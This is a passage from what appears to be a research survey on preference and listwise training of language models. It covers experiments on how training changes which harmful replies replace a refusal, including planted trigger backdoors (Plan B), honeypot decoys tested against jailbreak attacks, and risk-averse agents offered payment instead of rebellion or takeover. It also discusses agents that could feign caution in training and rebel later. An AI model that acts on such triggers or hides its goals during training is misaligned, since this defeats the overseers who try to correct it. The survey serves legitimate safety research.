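They prove that the worst ranking lists the responses from lowest score to highest, so a computer can find it by sorting instead of trying every order. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the worst ranking has a loss of 3.72, and ρ = 0.05 raises the total from 0.72 to 0.87. Training now penalizes large gaps between scores, which makes the model less confident in any single ranking.

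Haldar and colleagues treat each response on a list as partly a winner, for the responses it beats, and partly a loser, for those that beat it. Training raises the relative scores of responses that mostly win and lowers those of responses that mostly lose. The method has several versions, which differ in how they measure the difference between winners and losers. In the version based on total variation, the ideal solution only sorts responses into two groups, because it gives the same score to every response that wins more than it loses. In theory, this version resembles the weaker demand that acceptable options rank above unacceptable ones, though real training stops well before reaching that solution.

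### What listwise training gains

Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts that each had several responses ranked by a reward model. They then had a language model compare the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 also has a version that corrects for answer length.

| Loss and ranking information used | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
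|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Mallows, one pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows, top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| Mallows, top three of five | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| Mallows, all five in order | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

Changing the choice model while still using pairs produced much of the improvement over DPO. Adding the top two of five responses helped further, but ranking the lower ones brought no clear benefit. Tang and Feng suggest that the order among weaker responses adds noise because it is harder to judge. However, the gain over DPO nearly disappears in the length-corrected column, where an older pairwise method, SimPO, does best at 44.2%. Both benchmarks judge only one response per prompt, so they measure the model's choice but not how it orders the alternatives.

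Wu and colleagues tested whether models learned the order by training them on lists of four responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated answers, and comparing the models' scores with reference rankings. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For Qwen3-8B, DPO reached 0.316 and Plackett–Luce 0.362, which means they ordered 66% and 68% of pairs correctly. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO was slightly ahead. The robust loss with ρ = 0.05 slightly reduced accuracy on clean data, but it helped when the researchers moved a worse response to the top of every training list. Qwen3-8B then scored 0.039 with DPO, 0.103 with Plackett–Luce and 0.146 with the robust loss. If these are relative scores, like the ones in the loss, they show what training changed rather than which response the model is more likely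 to give.

In another experiment, the model generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. For the larger model, going from two responses per prompt to four didn't help by itself. The share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's fell from 67.2% to 65.6%. With protection against wrong labels (ρ = 0.05), the share was 69.5% for two responses and 71.9% for four, so this protection mattered at least as much as the longer list.

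Haldar and colleagues ran the most direct later test of whether training produces a ranking in the model's probabilities. They had models of different abilities write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked the responses with a reward model, and kept only prompts with clearly separated scores. They then ordered the responses by the trained model's average log-probability per token. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 369 new prompts.

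| | Pairs in the right order | Best response first | All five in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Before training | 67.9% | 29.3% | 3.0% |
| Plackett–Luce | 68.5% | 30.5% | 4.4% |
| Mallows | 69.1% | 29.8% | 4.3% |
| Haldar and colleagues, reverse KL | 69.8% | 29.8% | 5.1% |
| Haldar and colleagues, total variation | 70.0% | 28.4% | 4.8% |

The new methods order pairs better than the others, but the best of them still gets the complete order wrong 95% of the time. It orders pairs only two percentage points better than the untrained model, so most of the ability to rank was there before the training. Even that ability may be shallow, because one of the five responses came from a much weaker model, which lost about 91% of its comparisons before the researchers filtered the prompts. Always putting that response last and guessing the rest would get about 66%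 of pairs right.

A better ranking needn't mean a better first choice. The total-variation version ordered the most pairs correctly, but it put the best response first slightly less often than the untrained model did. A model's written answers can also improve much more than its ranking. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same method raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 48.6% to only 55.4%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 81% of the time. The untrained model was easy to beat because it had never learned to follow instructions. Still, a developer who looked only at the answers would greatly overestimate how much of the ranking the model had learned.

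### Why relative scores don't fix probabilities

The DPO and Plackett–Luce losses depend only on differences between responses' relative scores, so no amount of correct ranking data on the same responses can determine how much probability they get in total. If training halves the probability of every listed response, every score falls by the same amount and the loss doesn't change. The lost probability has to go to responses that aren't on the list, and the loss doesn't affect which ones.

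In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show that this happens in practice and call it likelihood displacement. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

Their explanation is based on how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and the token's score depends on how closely that vector lines up with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words share, such as negation, and the remainder can point toward a word with the opposite meaning. The problem tends to be worse when the model represents the two responses more similarly.

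The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models, which already refused most dangerous requests, refuse more often. For each request they sampled two replies and labeled a refusal as better than any other reply. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. The refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests not seen in training.

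Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose replies the model represented most differently prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Those pairs were more likely to contain one refusal and one reply that wasn't a refusal. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply also prevented the drop, but it helped less. The models were small and the dataset narrow, and Razin and colleagues note that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction training. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rank everything for its own sake. Models became safer when trained to prefer acceptable replies over unacceptable ones, but training on comparisons between two acceptable replies made harmful replies more likely. Pairs without a refusal had a similar effect, which matters for any plan to train preferences among bad responses.

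### Whether the lists contain harmful responses

Most listwise experiments test the quality of responses, not their safety. Tang and Feng, Wu and colleagues, and Haldar and colleagues all use UltraFeedback prompts, which are mostly ordinary requests, and the lowest-ranked response is usually just a poor answer. In Haldar and colleagues' data, that response came from the weakest of the five generators about 80% of the time. If a model learns to rank a clumsy explanation below a clear one, that is weak evidence that it would rank a dangerous plan below a useless one.

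Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, train on lists that include harmful responses. For each of 3,000 harmful requests, they sampled five responses from models that reason before they answer. A language model rated the safety of the reasoning and of the answer separately, from 1 to 5. The researchers turned the ratings into target probabilities over the five responses, in which one extra point makes a response about 55 times as likely. They then trained the models' relative scores for the responses to match these targets. They also trained the models to stay close to the reference model on harmless requests.

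For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average rate of unsafe answers on three benchmarks fell from 59.9% to 1.1%, and the average rate of unsafe reasoning fell from 72.5% to 7.0%. Against the same model, attacks that supply the start of a harmful reply succeeded 1.7% of the time, down from 91.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the success rate of attacks spread over several turns fell much less, from 60.1% to 50.0%.

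These are large gains, but the harm was common to begin with. A harmful reply with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear in only about 0.5% of five-sample lists. Yun and colleagues also discarded requests on which all five responses got the same rating, which removes most requests that a model reliably refuses. The training therefore has the same difficulty with rare responses as the methods discussed in the case for limiting the probability of harmful options. The main comparisons also don't distinguish the benefit of ranking the whole list from that of rating the reasoning and the answer separately.

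To test the lower ranks directly, researchers could train a model to rank a refusal above a vague reply and a vague reply above a harmful one, then make the refusal unavailable and record what the model does. None of these papers includes this test. Haldar and colleagues measure complete rankings of ordinary responses, and Yun and colleagues measure how often unsafe text appears when every response is still available.

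## Training models to prefer the less harmful failure

To see what a model does when it can't refuse, researchers can plant a flaw that stops it from refusing. Stastny (2025) described experiments of this kind in *Plan B*, a talk about then-unpublished work. Stastny's motive was that some misaligned AI systems would do more damage than others, so developers may want a backup in case alignment fails. Stastny expected a paper to follow, but none appears to have come out.

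### Plan B

The experiments had two stages. In the first, the researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests usefully whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and to refuse them otherwise. In the second, they trained the model without ever showing it the trigger, using three kinds of preference pair:

- a refusal over a useful answer to a harmful request
- a refusal over a useless answer, meaning a vague or misleading one
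- a useless answer over a useful one

They also trained the model to help with harmless requests, so that it wouldn't refuse everything or answer everything badly. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

The experiment used Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small (about 22 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 32B. After the first stage, a language model judge rated the triggered answers about 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Training only on refusals barely changed that score. Training on all three kinds of pair sharply reduced the most harmful answers, although a few remained. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed.

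Training without the trigger can change what the trigger produces. Stastny had seen the same effect in an earlier experiment, which trained GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" to a trigger and then, without the trigger, to write everything in lowercase. In some versions, the second round of training destroyed the triggered behavior. In another, the model still meowed every time, but in lowercase about half the time, which it had never done before.

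The planted behavior is fragile, so the ranking might have worked only because useless answers are strange training data. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested a control that replaces the useless answers with refusals in German. At first this weakened the triggered behavior considerably. Stastny thought this was because every English refusal in the training data was the same stock sentence, which made a German one very unexpected. When the researchers used more natural refusals written by Claude Sonnet, the German control still did better than refusal-only training, but Plan B did better than both. The German refusals mainly made the model refuse more often when the trigger was present, while Plan B mainly made its answers less useful.

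As a side effect, Plan B made the models refuse somewhat less often in general, because preference training raises the probability of the preferred reply, and in some pairs that reply was a useless answer. The extra answers were almost never useful, but Stastny wanted much more testing before any company adopted the method.

Stastny tentatively suggested that the first stage firmly taught the model whether to refuse but left open how useful its answers had to be, so later training could still change their usefulness. If so, the method might fail on a model with a firm goal of causing harm. Stastny also expected that continually repeating the first stage would eventually make the useful answers resistant to Plan B.

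### Honeypots

Much like the trigger, an attack on a safety-trained model changes the prompt until a refusal is no longer the model's first choice. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examines which harmful replies are then likely to replace the refusal. It scores about 5,000 such replies for harmfulness and calculates the probability that each of nine chat models assigns to them.

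All nine models gave the most harmful replies the highest average probability per token. For Llama-3-8B, this average was about 38% higher in the most harmful group of replies than in the least harmful group. The difference ranged from 21% for Phi-3-mini to almost 300% for a small Gemma 3 model. This doesn't show that the models favor harm itself, because incoherent replies are both less harmful and less likely. For most of the models, the probabilities also varied more within a group than between groups. Still, the results suggest that a model whose refusal fails won't fall back on a harmless answer by default.

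Simko and colleagues built a dataset of 5,000 honeypots, decoy replies that look harmful but offer little usable help. The first step in one honeypot, about writing hate mail, is to find invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. People rated the honeypots' usefulness at 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.38 for real harmful replies. Ordinary automatic judges flagged both kinds about equally often. A stricter judge, which looked for usable guidance, flagged 78% of the real replies and 36% of the honeypots, so some of the honeypots may not have been harmless.

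#### The preference loss

Let s(y) be the average log-probability per token of reply y. The added loss is

log(1 + e^(−β × (s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m))),

where β sets the strength of the preference and m is the margin by which the honeypot should win. A separate penalty applies to both kinds of reply whenever s rises above a threshold, by default −5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.7%. The training therefore tries to make both replies unlikely and the harmful one even less likely.

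Unlike DPO, this loss doesn't compare the model with a reference model. A model can satisfy DPO's objective while still giving the worse reply a higher probability, and reference models tend to give honeypots a much lower probability than real harmful replies. Simko and colleagues dropped the reference model for this reason, and the new loss reversed the order. The honeypots' average was 3.53 points below that of the harmful replies without the preference term, and 0.62 to 0.85 points above it with the term.

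#### Results under attack

Simko and colleagues added honeypots to the likelihood penalty just described and to another defense, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. The table shows the success rate of an automated attacker that adapts to each model. "Harmful" is the average verdict of four judges, and "usable" is the verdict of the stricter judge alone.

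| | Harmful, no honeypots | Harmful, honeypots | Usable, no honeypots | Usable, honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, likelihood penalty | 78.6% | 59.9% | 58.1% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breaking | 47.4% | 54.6% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, likelihood penalty | 74.0% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, circuit breaking | 72.8% | 55.1% | 44.4% | 8.3% |

The models decoded greedily in this test, so the training had changed which reply ranked first once the attacker had altered the prompt. Honeypots made Llama-3 with circuit breaking perform worse. Simko and colleagues had chosen the strongest preference setting for that model because they tuned it against a different attack. They suspect the setting was too strong for this attack.

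Six outside safety researchers rated samples of Qwen-3's replies and found the same improvement. On the 0-to-4 scale, honeypots lowered average usefulness from 2.43 to 1.71 with the likelihood penalty and from 1.95 to 0.84 with circuit breaking. With circuit breaking, the refusal rate also rose from 25% to 57%, so part of that gain came from more refusals rather than less harmful failures.

Under a third, stronger attack, however, honeypots raised the average rate of harmful replies in three of the four combinations of model and defense. On Llama-3 with circuit breaking, for example, it rose from 77% to 92%. The models lost little ordinary ability, at most about 1.5 percentage points on four standard benchmarks.

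Simko and colleagues found that more plausible honeypots worked better than obvious nonsense for Llama-3. When the honeypots were obvious nonsense, the stricter judge found usable guidance in every reply that the ordinary judge flagged as harmful. With more plausible honeypots, that share fell to 47%. The researchers think a decoy very unlike a real harmful reply does little to change what the model says in its place. Plausibility made little difference for Qwen-3.

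### Learning from wrong answers only

Ranking wrong answers can also help when nobody knows the right one. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on pairs of wrong answers, with the less wrong one preferred. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11. Their experiments covered seven language models and eight datasets.

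They first asked whether language models can judge which of two wrong answers is better. Averaged over all methods, the judgments were right 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method had GPT-4o score each answer and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps in score. It was right on 70.9% of those pairs.

Yao and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on 4,000 such pairs for each of several versions of the experiment. The table gives results for the version with the largest average gain in accuracy. Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy, so lower is better.

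| | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge puzzles | 55.5% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 27.3% |
| Short biographies | 2.7% | 12.9% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 67.7% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Shortest paths | 14.2% | 30.3% | 64.9% | 52.2% |

Accuracy rose by 7 points on average, nearly all of it on the two open-ended tasks. Calibration improved on those tasks but got slightly worse on the multiple-choice ones. A version that used direct comparisons instead of scores cut calibration error by 9.4 points on average. On two related tasks that the models hadn't trained on, accuracy hardly changed, but the remaining wrong answers became less wrong.

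The DPO loss depends only on the replies in each pair and doesn't determine where any lost probability goes, so it is surprising that a model can learn right answers from wrong ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that training a model to prefer less wrong answers sometimes leads it to a correct one. That is plausible for paths, where 11, 8 and 5 lie along one scale. But the accuracy of the preference labels barely correlated with how much the model's accuracy improved, so some of the gain may have come from something other than the order of the answers. Training on randomly ordered pairs would help test this.

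The result may not transfer to harm. A useless answer to a dangerous request isn't a step toward a refusal, so a model that learns to prefer useless answers has no obvious reason to refuse more often. Yao and colleagues also limit their claims to questions with definite answers and warn that, on social questions, people may disagree about which of two bad statements is less wrong.

### Risk aversion as a safeguard

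The same idea can apply to an agent's goals. Failed alignment training may leave an agent with an unintended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill propose training agents so that even those with such a goal would prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over the world. Unlike Thornley's shutdown proposal, which leaves some options unranked, this one gives the agent a definite ranking.

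They recommend an agent that values wealth w, in dollars, at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α makes the agent more cautious. With α = 0.01, $1,000 is already worth 0.99995 and the whole universe is worth 1. Suppose the agent thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebelling is worth 0.5, and a promise of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is higher once x reaches about $394. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. An agent with an α 10,000 times smaller would need about $3.94 million. An agent with no risk aversion would need a promise of about 98% of everything it could seize.

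The scheme stops working when the agent thinks it would be more likely to win than to be paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but hope that earlier, weaker agents would already have revealed their misalignment in exchange for payment and helped to align later ones. Too much caution can also lead the agent to steal. With α = 1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than earn $394 with a 51% chance of payment.

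A larger worry is that training can offer only small gambles, while safety depends on what the agent does when it could win an enormous prize. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on written choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked it to choose between a safe option called "Cooperate" and a risky one called "Rebel" with an astronomically large prize. Before training, the model chose "Cooperate" about 2% of the time. Training it to imitate risk-averse answers raised that to 70%, and DPO raised it to 52%.

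This generalization is substantial but not enough for a safeguard. A model that rebels 30% of the time has a 66% chance of rebelling at least once in three independent opportunities. The test also used hypothetical questions and a model with no hidden goal. An agent that already had the goal of taking over could choose the cautious gambles in training and still rebel later.

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that their method would probably fail against such an agent. They hope agents will learn risk aversion before they can scheme, because it is simple and easy to reward accurately. A computer can calculate the right choice between two gambles, whereas checking whether an agent followed a complicated instruction is much harder. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. This supports the claim that models can learn risk aversion quickly,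 but it doesn't show that they would stay risk-averse when the stakes are high.

### Why not remove the harmful options?

If training can affect a model's lower-ranked options, developers might do better to remove the harmful ones than to rank them. A listener at Stastny's talk made this point, saying that the method might as well be Plan A, and Stastny was sympathetic. But in those experiments, making a failure less harmful was easier than preventing it. Training the model to prefer useless answers had a large effect on the triggered answers, while training it only to refuse had almost none.

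Developers can also combine refusal training with training that makes the remaining failures less harmful, as Simko and colleagues did. Suppose a model still fails once in 10,000 requests after refusal training, and 90% of those failures produce usable harmful answers. Cutting that share to 10% reduces the number of usable harmful answers ninefold, as much as making all failures nine times rarer would.

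The objection is stronger when developers have good examples of the right behavior. On three of their tasks, Yao and colleagues also trained on pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, which raised accuracy by an average of 13.4 points. The wrong-only version in the table raised it by about 6 points on the same tasks. Mixing the two kinds of pair gave the best calibration, so wrong-only pairs were more useful as a supplement to right-wrong pairs than as a replacement for them.

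If a model mistakes an innocent request for a dangerous one, a refusal is merely annoying, but a useless answer that is false and convincing can mislead the person who asked. Simko and colleagues checked whether their models had become less truthful on ordinary questions. Scores on a truthfulness benchmark mostly rose slightly, which is reassuring about ordinary questions but not about innocent requests that look harmful.

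### Do failures become more common?

Rewarding a lesser failure can make a model fail more often, as the drop in refusals under Plan B suggests. Simko and colleagues measured the tradeoff by varying the strength of the preference for honeypots. The last column below is the product of the first two and approximates the rate of usable harm.

| Strength of the preference | Attacks that produced a harmful reply | Share of those that were usable | Usable harm overall |
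|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 58.1% | 34% |
| Weak | 54.7% | 46.5% | 25% |
| Medium | 59.5% | 47.1% | 28% |
| Strong | 66.4% | 43.2% | 29% |

A strong preference made failures more common than no preference did, but resulted in less usable harm. A weak preference resulted in the fewest failures and the least usable harm. With a medium preference, failures were more common than with a weak one and about as likely to be usable. With a strong preference, each failure was less likely to be usable than with a weak one, but there were enough additional failures that usable harm was still higher.

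This risk is greater in reinforcement learning. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* studies agents that earn 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a value in between, for a safe fallback such as admitting that they can't solve a problem. An agent that succeeds with probability p earns more on average by falling back whenever p is below c. Early in training, p is low almost everywhere, so the agent can learn to fall back every time before it has learned the task. In a maze experiment, this happened at every tested value of c from 0.3 up. At c = 0.1, the agent almost stopped using the fallback.

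The same thing could happen with harmful replies. Suppose a model under attack refuses 1% of the time, gives a useless answer 9% of the time and gives a useful one 90% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The average reward is 0.055. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the push on each option's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is about 0.009 for the refusal and 0.040 for the useless answer. Training pushes up the useless answer's score about four times as hard as the refusal's, even though the refusal earns twice the reward.

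The paper's remedy is to maximize

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the agent always has a strong incentive to make success more common again. If the refusal counts as success and the useful answer as an error, with c = 0.5, the pushes in the example become 0.54 for the refusal and 0.36 for the useless answer. On a set of competition math problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. The experiments covered mazes, math problems and Minesweeper, where the fallback is an acceptable outcome, so they don't show how well the remedy works when the fallback is a lesser harm.
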